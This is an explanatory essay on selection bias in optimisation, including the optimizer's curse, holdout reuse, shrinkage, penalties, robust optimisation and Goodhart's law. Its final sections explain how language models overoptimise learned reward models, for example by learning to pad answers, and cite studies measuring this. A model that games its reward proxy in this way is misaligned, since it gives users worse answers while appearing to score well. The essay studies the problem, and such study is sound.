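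No single correction was best in all their simulations. When the versions were similar, *cross-fitting* worked best. It picks the winner on one part of the data, scores it on another, then swaps the parts and averages the scores. When one version was clearly better, the uncorrected score was best, because there was little bias to remove and every correction adds noise. If a company needs to know whether the winner beats its current page, that noise may make the corrected estimate too uncertain to justify a switch.

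Berman and colleagues recommend choosing the winner by plain averages over all the data. Correcting the reported score afterwards cannot reduce regret, because regret depends only on which version the company picks.

### Candidates that depend on earlier scores

The √(ln k/m) guarantee requires the learner to fix all the candidates in advance. In practice, people look at a score, change their model and try again. Each score then carries some information about the held-out examples into the next candidate.

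Suppose the learner finds out only whether each new candidate beats the previous best. The first result can lead to two different second candidates, each of those to two different third ones, and so on. After k rounds, the learner has tried only k of the almost 2^k candidates it could have reached. The guarantee has to cover all of them, and since ln(2^k) is proportional to k, the error bound worsens from order √(ln k/m) to order √(k/m).

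A simple attack shows that errors of this size can occur. Someone who knows none of the answers to a test of 10,000 yes-or-no questions submits 1,000 lists of random guesses and sees the error rate of each. They reverse every list with an error rate above 50%, then take a majority vote of the lists on each question. After the reversals, each list is slightly better than chance on this test, and voting combines these small advantages. The combined answers have an error rate of about 40%, compared with about 48.4% for the best single list. On new questions, this person would still be wrong half the time.

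Blum and Hardt describe a similar attack in *The Ladder* (2015), and a defence for competitions that publish a ranking. The organiser announces a new score only if it beats the previous best by at least a step η, and otherwise repeats the old one. The score can improve at most 1/η times, so participants learn much less about the test. A larger step reveals less but makes the published score coarser. With the best choice of η, the error of the leading score is of order (ln(km)/m)^(1/3). Ignoring constants, this is 0.12 for 1,000 submissions and 10,000 questions, compared with 0.32 for √(k/m).

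Dwork, Feldman, Hardt and colleagues take a related approach in *The reusable holdout* (2015). Their procedure compares a candidate's score on the training examples with its score on held-out examples. If the two nearly agree, it returns the training score, which reveals almost nothing new about the held-out set. Otherwise it returns the held-out score plus random noise.

Ordinary research on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) has caused less damage than the worst case allows. Recht, Roelofs, Schmidt and Shankar tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). Researchers had compared image classifiers for years on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Recht and colleagues collected a new test set by following the original procedure as closely as possible, and the classifiers' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on it than on the original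 test set.

Repeated use of the old test set does not seem to be the main reason. Improvements on the old photographs corresponded to larger improvements on the new ones, and the ranking of the models stayed much the same. If researchers had merely been fitting chance features of the old test set, the improvements should have shrunk or vanished on the new photographs. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new photographs were slightly harder. Different classifiers also make many of the same mistakes, which reduces the bias from picking the best score.

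Companies can also select a lucky score on more recent language model rankings. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan, Wang and colleagues examined Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by visitors' votes on pairs of answers. They found that some companies could test several versions privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and their errors independent, the best score would be about two standard errors too high on average. Readers who see only the published score cannot correct for this, because they do not know how many versions were tested.

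## Reducing the harm of optimising a small batch

A learner can correct a misleading batch score without getting a better solution. Suppose three flour suppliers have batch losses of 4.0, 4.2 and 4.5, and the baker knows that such scores are 0.3 too low on average. Adding 0.3 to each still leaves the first supplier with the lowest loss, because shifting every score by the same amount doesn't change their order. The corrected score does help with budgeting and with comparisons to an option whose loss is known. A fourth supplier with a known loss of 4.1 looks worse than the first before the correction, but better after it raises the first supplier's score to 4.3.

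A method can reduce regret only by changing which solution the learner picks. It can do this by using more examples, bringing in other knowledge, or making the solution less sensitive to the batch.

### Fresh examples and growing batches

If a simulator can generate examples with little computation, drawing fresh ones avoids the problem of a fixed batch. It also gives an unbiased score without extra work, as long as the learner records the loss of the current θ on each new example before using that example to change θ.

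Fresh sampling needs many examples. A thousand steps with 32 examples each take 32,000 examples, so a learner with only 320 runs out after ten steps and must stop or reuse them. Fresh sampling also doesn't extract more information from a given number of examples, since one pass with shrinking steps only takes the baker to the batch solution.

Another approach is to enlarge the batch as the optimisation proceeds. A rough estimate of the slope is enough to show the right direction far from the optimum, and precision only matters closer to it. Suppose the baker has 1,024 days on record, starts 10 units away from θ*, and moves halfway to the minimum of the current batch at every step. Ten steps on all the records take 10,240 slope calculations and leave the expected regret 10% above that of the exact batch solution. If the baker instead starts with two days, doubles the batch at each step until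 it includes all the records, and then takes two more steps, the expected regret is within 4% of that of the exact batch solution after 4,094 calculations.

Growing the batch reduces computation, but the final regret still depends on the total number of examples. A growing batch therefore does not help a baker with only four days of records.

When there are only a few options, the learner can test the most promising ones on new examples to see whether the leader was just lucky. A reader of *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*, a forum post about Smith and Winkler's work, recommends this and compares it to trying to disprove that the apparent winner is great.

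### Bayesian shrinkage

Smith and Winkler's remedy combines each estimate with what the learner knew beforehand. Suppose the true losses of the options follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance τ² (the *prior*). The batch loss V of an option is its true loss L plus a normal error with variance σ²/n. Given V, the probability density of L is proportional to

exp[−(L − μ)²/(2τ²) − n(V − L)²/(2σ²)].

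This is a normal curve, so its mean is at its peak, where

(L − μ)/τ² = n(V − L)/σ².

Solving for L gives the *shrunk* estimate:

μ + κ(V − μ), with κ = τ²/(τ² + σ²/n).

Each estimate moves towards the prior mean until only a fraction κ of its original distance remains. With τ = 1 and σ = 3, κ is 0.1 for one example, 0.5 for nine and 0.9 for 81. An option that scores 2 units below the prior mean is therefore corrected to 0.2, 1 or 1.8 units below it.

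The table applies this to a choice among ten options with independent true losses and errors.

| Examples per option, n | Fraction kept, κ | Lowest batch loss | Same option after shrinkage | Its true loss | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | −4.87 | −0.49 | −0.49 | 1.05 |
| 9 | 0.5 | −2.18 | −1.09 | −1.09 | 0.45 |
| 81 | 0.9 | −1.62 | −1.46 | −1.46 | 0.08 |

*Averages relative to the prior mean, for τ = 1 and σ = 3. The best of the ten options averages −1.54.*

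Shrinkage removes the optimism completely if the prior is right. An ordinary batch loss is correct on average for a given true loss, but the learner knows only the batch loss. The shrunk estimate is correct on average for a given batch. Since the learner's choice depends only on the batch, the shrunk estimate for the chosen option is also correct on average.

Shrinkage doesn't change the expected regret here, because it moves all ten estimates towards the same mean by the same proportion, which leaves their order unchanged.

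### When shrinkage changes the choice

The correction can change the ranking when some estimates are more precise than others. Suppose the baker has 81 deliveries from one supplier, with an average cost 0.5 below the prior mean, and a single delivery from another supplier, with a cost 2 below it. With τ = 1 and σ = 3, the corrected scores are 0.45 and 0.2 below the mean. The baker should choose the supplier with the longer record, although the other has the lower batch loss.

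A reader of *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. Each box has a label showing the number of coins plus the difference between two rolls of a die. One box uses a one-sided die, so its label of 50 is exact. The other nine use a 20-sided die, and their labels are 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. The box marked 60 looks best, but each of those nine boxes contains 45 coins.

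The labels contain enough information to avoid this mistake. The nine uncertain ones average 48.6 and have a variance of 71.5. The dice account for 66.5 of that variance, which leaves about 5 for real differences between the boxes. Each uncertain label should therefore keep only 5/71.5, or 7%, of its distance from the average. This shrinks the label of 60 to 49.4, so the box with exactly 50 coins becomes the best choice.

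Estimating the prior from the options themselves is a simple form of *hierarchical* modelling, which assumes that the options' values come from a common distribution and estimates that distribution too. According to *The optimizer's curse*, Smith and Winkler's paper and one the blogger published a year later both use hierarchical Bayesian analysis. However, nine boxes give only a rough estimate of the common distribution. If the leftover variance had come out as 10 instead of 5, the box marked 60 would have narrowly won.

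A wrong prior also distorts the scores. If μ is 1 too low and all errors are equally large, the choice stays the same, but the corrected scores are too low by 0.9 with one example, 0.5 with nine and 0.1 with 81. Assuming too large a τ leaves some of the optimism in place, and assuming too small a τ makes the winner look worse than it is.

When errors are unequal, a wrong prior can also lead to a wrong choice. If the baker's μ is 1 too low, the supplier with 81 deliveries gets a corrected score 0.55 below the true prior mean. The supplier with a single delivery gets a score 1.1 below it, so the baker chooses that one. An overly favourable prior gives the most help to the options with the least data, because their scores depend on it most.

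One reader of the forum post objected that it isn't obvious which prior to use, and another that the adjustment just produces new estimates with the same problem. The second objection fails if the prior is right, because choosing the lowest shrunk estimate then introduces no optimistic bias. If the prior is a guess, some of the bias can return.

### Penalties and constraints

A penalty discourages solutions that the learner considers implausible. Instead of L_n(θ), the learner minimises

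L_n(θ) + λR(θ),

where R measures how implausible θ is and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the baker penalises half the squared distance from last year's order, which is b units away from the best order θ*. The solution then covers only a fraction κ = 1/(1 + λ) of the distance from last year's order to the batch solution. When demand has variance 1,

expected regret = [κ²/n + (1 − κ)²b²]/2.

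The first term is the scatter, which shrinks with κ, and the second is the displacement caused by the pull towards last year's order. With four days of records and λ = 1, the penalty halves the expected regret from 0.125 to 0.0625 if last year's order was b = 0.5 from the optimum, but raises it to 0.53 if b = 2. The penalty reduces regret only if b is below 0.87. It halves the optimism whatever the value of b, so the batch score becomes more accurate even when the penalty increases regret.

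Setting λ to σ²/(nτ²) gives the same κ as Bayesian shrinkage with prior variance τ². For the ten options, shrinkage changed only the scores, but here it changes θ and therefore the number of loaves.

A constraint rules out some solutions. If the baker may not go more than half a unit from last year's order, batch solutions within that range stay as they are and more extreme ones move to its edge. This protects against batches whose solutions are far off or that have no minimiser. But if θ* lies outside the range, some regret remains however many examples the baker collects.

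### Early stopping

A learner can also limit the influence of the batch by stopping the optimiser before it reaches the minimum. If the baker starts from last year's order and each step covers a tenth of the remaining distance to the batch solution, then after t steps

κ = 1 − 0.9^t.

Seven steps cover 52% of the distance from the starting point to the batch optimum, which has nearly the same effect as a penalty with λ = 1. Like the penalty, stopping early reduces scatter but displaces the result, in this case towards the starting point. It also saves computation.

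With several parameters, gradient descent moves fastest in the directions where the batch objective curves most. Early stopping therefore keeps θ close to its starting value mainly in the flat directions. This would help the linear regression with 90 parameters and 100 examples, unless the signal also lies in those directions.

The learner still has to decide when to stop, usually by checking the score on a held-out set. The Optimizer's Information Criterion and cross-validation can help choose the strength of a penalty without a separate held-out set.

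### Distributionally robust optimisation

The portfolio investor who minimised the worst average loss over distributions close to the recorded one was using *distributionally robust optimisation*. In symbols, the learner chooses θ to minimise

max over Q near the batch of E_Q[ℓ(θ, x)],

where a radius limits how far the distribution Q may be from the recorded examples.

In one version, Q can have different weights on the examples. On the baker's four days, the order θ = 0.6 has losses of 0.045, 0.32, 0.32 and 0.045, which average 0.1825. If the root-mean-square deviation of the weights from 1/4 can be up to 40% of 1/4, the worst Q has weights of 35% on each of the two high-loss days and 15% on each of the others, which raises the average loss to 0.2375.

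The robust baker still orders 0.6. One costly day had too many customers for that order and the other had too few by the same amount, so giving both more weight doesn't favour a different order. Here the robust method only raises the average loss, and no reweighting of the four days can raise it above 0.32, while the true loss is 0.68.

In *On the Impossibility of Statistically Improving Empirical Optimization*, Lam (2021) describes how robust optimisation works like a penalty when the radius is small. If Q may only reweight the examples, the worst average loss is approximately the batch loss plus a multiple of the losses' standard deviation. This resembles the variance penalty that Swaminathan and Joachims use for logged decisions. If Q may also move the examples, with a limit on the average distance they move (the *Wasserstein* distance), the penalty depends on how steeply the loss can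 change with x, at least for losses that are convex in x.

Robust optimisation produces a solution with a higher average loss on the batch but less variation in its losses. Gotoh and colleagues show that, near the batch solution, a small amount of robustness δ raises the average batch loss only in proportion to δ², while reducing the variance of the losses in proportion to δ. Expected loss on new data may still rise or fall.

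With a suitable radius, the worst average is also, with high probability, an upper bound on the solution's true loss. Lam stresses that obtaining a reliable bound on the true loss is different from lowering it. *Robust Sample Average Approximation* (Bertsimas, Gupta and Kallus, 2014) proposes a robust method that has such guarantees for finite samples and keeps the good behaviour of the plain batch solution in large samples.

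### Can another method beat the plain batch solution?

Lam argues that in regular problems with many examples, none of these modifications can improve on minimising the batch objective. His main theorem assumes that the solution depends smoothly on the data and on the strength of the modification, that the number of parameters is fixed, and that the strength goes to zero as the number of examples grows. He applies the result to penalties, robust optimisation and Bayesian methods, and extends it to problems with constraints.

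The baker's problem shows why this is plausible. Let d be the distance from θ* to the batch solution, and suppose that a modification shifts the solution by a further s. The regret is

(d + s)²/2 = d²/2 + ds + s²/2.

The first term is the regret of the plain batch solution. The middle term averages zero, because d is as likely to be positive as negative, but it makes the regret less predictable. The last term always adds to the regret. A shift of one standard error, 1/√n, doubles the expected regret, and a shift of half a standard error raises it by 25%. Much smaller shifts don't change it to leading order, and much larger ones raise it further.

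Lam's conclusion covers the whole distribution of the regret, not just its average. In the limit, anyone who dislikes high regret and also dislikes uncertainty about it would prefer the plain batch solution. (The technical term is *second-order stochastic dominance*.)

Gotoh and colleagues prove that one can always do better on average with a finite sample, if the learner may be optimistic as well as robust. An *optimistic* method minimises the lowest average loss over distributions near the batch, not the highest. Let δ be positive for robust methods and negative for optimistic ones. Restated for losses, their expansion of the expected loss on new data is

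loss of the plain batch solution − ρδ/(2n) + a cost proportional to δ².

The middle term arises because δ changes the scatter of the solution and the curvature of the objective at the solution. For a small enough δ, this linear effect exceeds the quadratic penalty for displacement. A slightly robust solution therefore performs better if ρ is positive, and a slightly optimistic one performs better if ρ is negative. The proof requires smooth, strictly convex losses and a nonzero ρ.

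Both results can hold because the advantage shrinks faster than the regret itself. The best δ is of order 1/n and the gain is of order 1/n², while the regret is of order 1/n. Lam multiplies the regret by n before taking the limit, so a gain of order 1/n² disappears. The penalty towards last year's order shows the same pattern. For b = 0.5 and the best possible λ at each n, the formula for expected regret gives:

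| Days on record, n | n × expected regret, plain | n × expected regret, best penalty | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 40 | 0.5 | 0.455 | 9% |
| 400 | 0.5 | 0.495 | 1% |

Lam acknowledges that penalties can reduce expected regret by an amount of order 1/n², but argues that the added variability outweighs this gain. With four days of the baker's records, however, the penalty with the best λ also reduces the standard deviation of the regret, from 0.18 to 0.08, because it makes the solution vary less. Gotoh and colleagues point out that Lam's expansion leaves out this effect on variability, although they expect his limiting result to hold if it is included.

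Lam's theorem also does not cover the case where the modification has no first-order effect at θ*. For example, if last year's order is exactly right, a strong penalty for departing from it reduces the regret at every n.

### Finding the improvement in practice

The best λ in the table depends on b, which the baker doesn't know. Gotoh and colleagues had the same difficulty when they tested an inventory problem. A seller buys items for 9 and sells them for 10, and unsold items are worthless. Demand is usually a little above 250 but falls well below it one time in ten. They generated 5,000 data sets, each with 30 recorded demands.

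The plain batch solution earned 189 on average with new demands, and the best optimistic solution earned 193. No robust solution beat the plain one. The highest possible expected profit under the stated demand distribution is about 191, so simulation error must have affected at least the 193 figure, and the size of the gain is uncertain. The optimistic solution's profits also varied much more from one new demand to the next.

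These averages use a δ that the researchers chose with knowledge of the true distribution. To see whether a seller could find it, they estimated δ with the *bootstrap*, which draws new data sets from the recorded one with replacement. With 30 demands, 88% of the estimates had the correct sign. Smaller samples leave more room for improvement, but with 15 demands only 49% of the estimates had the correct sign, so the seller would have done as well to choose between robustness and optimism by tossing a coin.

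### Comparisons on small samples

Outside knowledge can make up for some of the information missing from a small batch. In *When can we improve on sample average approximation for stochastic optimization?*, Anderson and Nguyen (2019) compared plain batch optimisation with four alternatives on samples of 10, 20 and 50. They combined ten quadratic cost functions of a single decision with five distributions and drew 1,000 samples for each setting.

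Only a Bayesian method, which was given the type of distribution and averaged over its possible parameters, consistently did better than the plain batch solution. Maximum likelihood was given the same information but used a single set of parameters. It slightly improved the results for two of the distributions and didn't improve them for the other three. When it also had to estimate the endpoints of the distribution, it overfitted and did worse than the plain batch solution. Smoothing the recorded data before optimising made the results worse.

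The fourth alternative, *bagging*, solves the problem on many resampled versions of the batch and averages the solutions. It did not help with these single decisions, and it can't help with the baker's squared loss because the resampled means average out to the original mean.

Bagging helped when Anderson and Nguyen chose portfolios of five stocks to minimise risk. It beat the plain batch solution in all five versions of the problem and achieved 30% to 40% of the improvement from the Bayesian and maximum likelihood methods, without using information about the type of distribution. The researchers simulated the returns, so the other two methods started from a correct model. With real stock prices, the advantage of those methods would depend on how well the model fits.

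Robust methods show a similar dependence on sample size. Anderson and Philpott (2019), in *Robust sample average approximation with small sample sizes*, derive conditions under which three kinds of robust solution improve on the plain batch solution. *A Distributionally Robust Optimization Approach to Quick Response Models under Demand Uncertainty* (2025) studies retail ordering. One robust model earned the highest profits with few records, but the plain solution overtook it as records accumulated. Another robust model, based on the Wasserstein distance, beat the plain solution at every sample size tested.

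*Data-driven Multistage Distributionally Robust Linear Optimization with Nested Distance* (2024) also reports that robust solutions have a clear advantage in small samples, which fades in larger ones. However, the researchers tuned the settings for the best out-of-sample performance. A learner with only a small batch can't tune them that way and should expect a smaller gain.

Lam does not expect plain batch optimisation to be the best method outside the conditions of his theorem. He cites inventory methods that do better at every sample size when the seller knows the type of demand distribution. Penalties that set most parameters to zero suit problems where only a few of many parameters matter. When the loss isn't smooth and regret falls only as 1/√n, a variance penalty sometimes restores the 1/n rate. A company that faces many similar problems can shrink their solutions towards a common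 one, so that each solution benefits from the data collected for the other problems.

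## What a finite sample shares with other proxy objectives

A larger batch or a well-chosen penalty helps the baker only if the records measure what the baker wants to know. Many proxies don't meet this condition. A school that wants its pupils to understand a subject optimises their exam results, and a video site that wants satisfied viewers optimises the time they spend watching. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". A batch average can also fail under such pressure, but for fewer reasons than an exam result can.

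### Four mechanisms

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, building on an earlier discussion by Garrabrant. Suppose the baker now owns a chain of shops and wants to know which makes the best bread.

*Regressional* failure occurs because selecting for a high proxy value also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal. If customer ratings reflect quality plus luck, the top-rated shop is probably both good and lucky. *Extremal* failure occurs when the proxy is pushed so far that its usual relationship to the goal no longer holds. Among ordinary loaves, a darker crust may go with better flavour, but a loaf baked as dark as possible is burnt.

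Both can happen even if the owner only chooses among existing shops and loaves. *Causal* failure requires the owner to change something. Good bread causes long queues, but closing a till also lengthens the queue without improving the bread. *Adversarial* failure requires someone else with different aims. Managers who are paid a bonus for high ratings may ask their relatives to submit some.

### Which of them a random batch produces

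Every random batch produces regressional failure, which is another name for value bias. When the errors are normal, the formula for Bayesian shrinkage describes it. Manheim and Garrabrant stress that nobody can avoid it with an inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) nevertheless treats it as the easiest of the four failures to overcome, because Bayesian methods correct for it.

A batch can also produce extremal failure if it contains too few examples of the situations that matter. Suppose one flour supplier costs 1 per delivery. Another charges nothing, but 1% of its deliveries are contaminated and cost the baker 10,000 each, so its true loss averages 100 per delivery. If the baker tries ten deliveries from each, there is a 90% chance that none are contaminated, in which case the baker picks the second supplier. With 1,000 trial deliveries from each, the chance of this mistake is about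 1 in 23,000.

Manheim and Garrabrant name too few observations as one cause of extremal failure. Another is a change of regime outside the range of the records, which more records from the same range don't help with. For example, records of thousands of loaves baked at 230 degrees don't show what happens at 300.

A random batch on its own produces neither causal nor adversarial failure, because the learner draws the examples before choosing θ and the choice cannot change them. Both failures can appear once the learner uses the solution. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, simulated a recommendation algorithm whose suggestions gradually shift what a user asks for. They scored 100,000 versions of the algorithm with a measure that underestimates this shift.

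The measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal, but the version that scored best on the measure reached only 986 on the goal, while the best version reached 56,539. The measure's error came from a wrong value for how easily the user forms habits, not from sampling.

### Sampling error and misspecification

Let P_n(θ) be the average of whatever loss the learner can measure on n examples, and let P(θ) be its expectation. The total error of the proxy is then

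P_n(θ) − L(θ) = [P_n(θ) − P(θ)] + [P(θ) − L(θ)].

The first bracket is *sampling error*, which more examples reduce. The second is misspecification, which is the same for every n.

Suppose the baker's assistant counts the customers each day but goes home before closing time, so every recorded demand is 0.5 units too low. The order that minimises the expected recorded loss is −0.5, while the best order is still 0. With n days on record,

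expected regret = (1/n + 0.25)/2.

More records reduce the first term and bring the baker closer to the wrong order. This baker still benefits, because a small batch often gives an even worse order. But more records can make a more cautious baker's order worse. Suppose this baker treats last year's order as if it were four extra days of records, and last year's order is exactly right. The solution then lies n/(n + 4) of the way from last year's order to the batch solution, and the expected regret is n/(8(n + 4)).

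| Days on record | Average gap between batch score and held-out score, first baker | Expected regret, first baker | Expected regret, cautious baker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.063 |
| 16 | 0.063 | 0.156 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.126 | 0.125 |

*Every record understates demand by 0.5. The held-out records come from the same assistant.*

The cautious baker does worse with every additional record, because the flawed records gradually outweigh a correct belief. With 1,000 days, the usual warning sign, a gap between the batch score and the held-out score, almost disappears because both scores contain the same error. A held-out set can reveal only errors that it does not share with the batch. If the owner stayed until closing on a single day and compared the two counts, the difference would reveal the mistake.

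### How the tails of the error matter

El-Mhamdi and Hoang study what happens to a goal G when someone selects ever more strictly on a measure M = G + error. They maximise, so for the baker G would be the negative of the true loss and M the negative of the batch loss. In most of their results the error is independent of G, and its *tail* (how quickly extreme errors become rare) determines what happens to G.

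| Goal | Error | Effect of stricter selection |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | The goal keeps rising, but its correlation with the measure fades among the selected options |
| Between 0 and 1 | Exponential | The goal rises to a plateau |
| Between 0 and 1 | Power law | The goal rises, then falls back towards the average of all options |
| Power law | Power law with a lighter tail | The correlation among the selected options approaches 1 |
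| Power law | Power law with a heavier tail | The correlation among the selected options becomes negative |

Two options show why the tail of the error distribution matters. If the learner accepts only options whose measure exceeds a threshold m, a good option with a goal of 1 needs an error above m − 1, and a bad option with a goal of 0 needs an error above m. If the errors are exponential with an average of 0.1, the good option is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely to pass, and raising the threshold above 1 doesn't change this ratio. If there are many options, with goals spread evenly between 0 and 1, the accepted ones have an average goal of 0.90 at every threshold above 1.

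If the probability density of the error falls as x^(−3.5), the good option is 5.7 times as likely as the bad one to pass a threshold of 2, but only 1.3 times as likely to pass a threshold of 10. A very high measure is almost certainly the result of a huge error, and huge errors are nearly as common among bad options as among good ones. If goal values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, raising the threshold from 2 to 10 lowers the average goal value of the accepted options from 0.64 to 0.52, close to the 0.5 that a random choice would give.

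When errors have heavy tails, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough limit on how selective one should be. Even if the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.99, selecting fewer than the top 14% can be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

In these cases the harm is the loss of an earlier gain. As long as the error is independent of the goal, selecting options whose proxy score passes a threshold cannot make the average goal value worse than choosing at random, because an option with a higher goal value is always at least as likely to pass. This guarantee does not hold without independence. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an error that has mean zero and the same variance for every value of the goal, but heavier tails for worse options. With this error, the expected goal value falls without limit as selection becomes stricter.

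Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, show that when the goal and the error are both normal and the goal has the larger variance, the goal keeps rising with the measure even if the goal and error are correlated. They call this case *benign* because the measure loses its correlation with the goal but remains useful for improving it. Progress can therefore continue when tails are thin, even though it plateaus with exponential errors.

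In their other example, the error is heavy-tailed and large errors are more common among bad options. As the threshold on the measure rises, the average goal falls towards its minimum, and at very high thresholds it is lower when the error has a lighter tail. The goal is exponentially distributed with mean 1, and the error is at least 1. If the density of the error falls as x^(−3), options with a measure above 100 have an average goal of about 0.0001. With x^(−4), the average is about 0.000001. The tail of the error is therefore not enough to predict the damage if the error depends on the goal.

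### What averaging over a batch does to the error

Averaging usually leads to the benign case. If the per-sample losses have finite variance, the error in a fixed solution's batch loss is approximately normal for large n. If the losses are bounded, as when a classifier is either right or wrong, Hoeffding's inequality rules out heavy tails at every n. When a learner selects among many such solutions, and their errors are equal in size and unrelated to their true losses, stricter selection yields a better solution on average, although the winning score increasingly overstates how good that solution is.

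An average of power-law errors still has a power-law far tail rather than a normal one, because one extreme example is enough to make the whole average extreme. With a density that falls as x^(−3.5), going from one example to 100 makes an extreme error of a given size about a thousand times rarer, but an error twice as large is still only 5.7 times rarer than that. Someone who compares five options will probably never see this tail, but an optimiser that searches through millions might.

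The assumption of independence is a bigger problem. In the baker's problem, the part of the error that affects the choice is −θx̄, whose standard deviation, |θ|/√n, grows with the distance from the optimum. For the supplier with rare contamination, ten clean deliveries understate the loss by its full value of 100. In both cases, favourable errors can be larger for bad solutions than for good ones.

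El-Mhamdi and Hoang regard overfitting as a case of Goodhart's law but leave open how to apply their theorems to it. The theorems require a probability distribution over solutions, and it is unclear which distribution describes the solutions a long optimisation reaches.

### A geometric account for policies

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain how optimising a proxy reward can first help and then hurt, even when the proxy's error is not random. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, counting later steps less. The expected reward is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state. In a finite environment, the achievable frequencies form a polytope, a shape with flat faces and corners, and an optimiser moves through it in the direction that raises the proxy reward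 fastest.

A walker in a field illustrates this in two dimensions. The true goal is to get as far east as possible, but the walker's instructions are to go north-east. At first, every metre north-east also takes the walker 0.71 metres further east. Then the walker reaches a river that runs north-north-west. The only way to get further north-east is to follow the bank, and each metre along it takes the walker 0.38 metres further north-east but 0.38 metres back west. Because of the river, following the same proxy now works against the true goal.

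The stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues requires an upper limit φ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. If the next step makes an angle a with the proxy, the angle between that step and the true reward could be as large as a + φ. The step is safe only if this sum is at most 90 degrees, which is equivalent to cos a ≥ sin φ. The optimiser should therefore stop as soon as

proxy gain per unit of distance < sin φ · (length of the proxy reward vector).

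The lengths and angles refer to directions in which a policy can move. For the walker, φ is 45 degrees, so sin φ is 0.71. The gain is 1 per metre in the open field and 0.38 along the river, so the walker should stop at the bank.

Karwowski and colleagues tested this on small grids, trees and random environments, with proxies at various distances from the true reward. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell. The stopping rule prevented every such fall, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it is designed for the worst possible true reward within the angle and the actual one is usually more favourable.

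When the reward is estimated from data, they suggest choosing φ partly based on the amount of data. That works for sampling error, which shrinks as the data grow. But misspecification leaves an angle that more data does not shrink, so someone who calculates φ from the sample size alone may stop too late for the guarantee to hold.

### Reward models learned from comparisons

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* combines sampling error with misspecification. People compare pairs of answers from a language model, and an engineer fits a *reward model*, usually another language model, to predict which answer they prefer. The engineer then trains the original model to produce answers with high predicted rewards. The reward model has sampling error because it is fitted to a fixed batch of comparisons. People may also prefer an answer for reasons other than correctness or usefulness. This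 is misspecification, and collecting more comparisons would not remove it.

The second optimisation adds another problem by changing which answers the reward model scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines the *reward-model generalization gap* as the difference between how well the model predicts preferences on its training distribution and how well it predicts them on answers from the optimised policy. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a similar effect by splitting the reward into true acceptability and a spurious feature that people happened to favour in the comparisons.

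Suppose people accept 70% of the long answers in the comparison data and 50% of the short ones. A reward model trained on this data could reasonably give longer answers higher scores. If the language model then learns to pad every answer, and people accept only 40% of padded answers, training has made it worse. A few hundred comparisons of padded answers would reveal the problem, whereas a million more comparisons of the original answers would only confirm the 70% and 50% rates.

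#### Experiments from 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far one can optimise such a proxy. Because human comparisons are expensive, they replaced the human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and defined its score as the true reward. They then trained smaller reward models on its outputs and optimised against those, using either reinforcement learning or *best-of-k sampling*, which draws k answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward.

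They measured the amount of optimisation by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is zero if the new policy gives every answer the same probability as the old one and grows as the two policies diverge. For best-of-k sampling it is ln k − (k − 1)/k, or about 6 for k = 1,000. If d is its square root, the gain in true reward from best-of-k sampling was close to

d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance it has completely disappeared.

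More comparisons led to higher true rewards and less overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size predicted preferences barely better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons for one pass substantially improved the true reward, but making four passes over the original comparisons did not. In this experiment, as with the fixed sets of game levels, the number of distinct examples mattered more than how often the learner used them.

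Gao and colleagues also related their results to the four mechanisms. If the proxy were the true reward plus independent normal noise, the true reward would always rise with the proxy. It eventually fell, so regressional failure could not fully explain the results. They attributed the fall mainly to extremal failure, as the optimised answers moved away from those in the comparisons. They did not expect adversarial failure from the models of that time, and they warned that their formulas might not hold for more capable ones. Their setup also left out any difference between what people choose and what they want.

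They also calculated the effect of periodically collecting new comparisons and refitting the reward model. Under simplifying assumptions, k rounds of reinforcement learning add an amount proportional to d ln k to the true reward. The gain comes from reducing the extremal part of the error, while the regressional part remains.

#### How much optimisation the comparisons can support

The 2022 experiments did not yield a clear formula for the effect of data size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They model the true rewards of all possible answers as independent normal variables with standard deviation σ, and let p be the fraction of answers that are relevant to a given question. With n comparisons and a limit K on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the expected gain in true reward is at most

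σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pn)}).

The part with n follows from counting. The n comparisons involve at most 2n different answers, of which about 2pn are relevant to the question. The learner has no data on any other answer, so it can do no better than pick the best of those 2pn. The √(2 ln k) bound on the value bias among k tied options therefore limits this gain too. Aouad and colleagues also show how to choose comparisons that come within a constant factor of the limit.

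The formula implies that K should grow in proportion to ln n. Optimising less than this wastes some of the information in the comparisons. In the theory, if the proxy is the average true reward given the comparisons, optimising more neither helps nor harms, because the expected proxy reward equals the expected true reward. A decline like the one in the 2022 experiments requires a reward model with worse errors than this ideal one.

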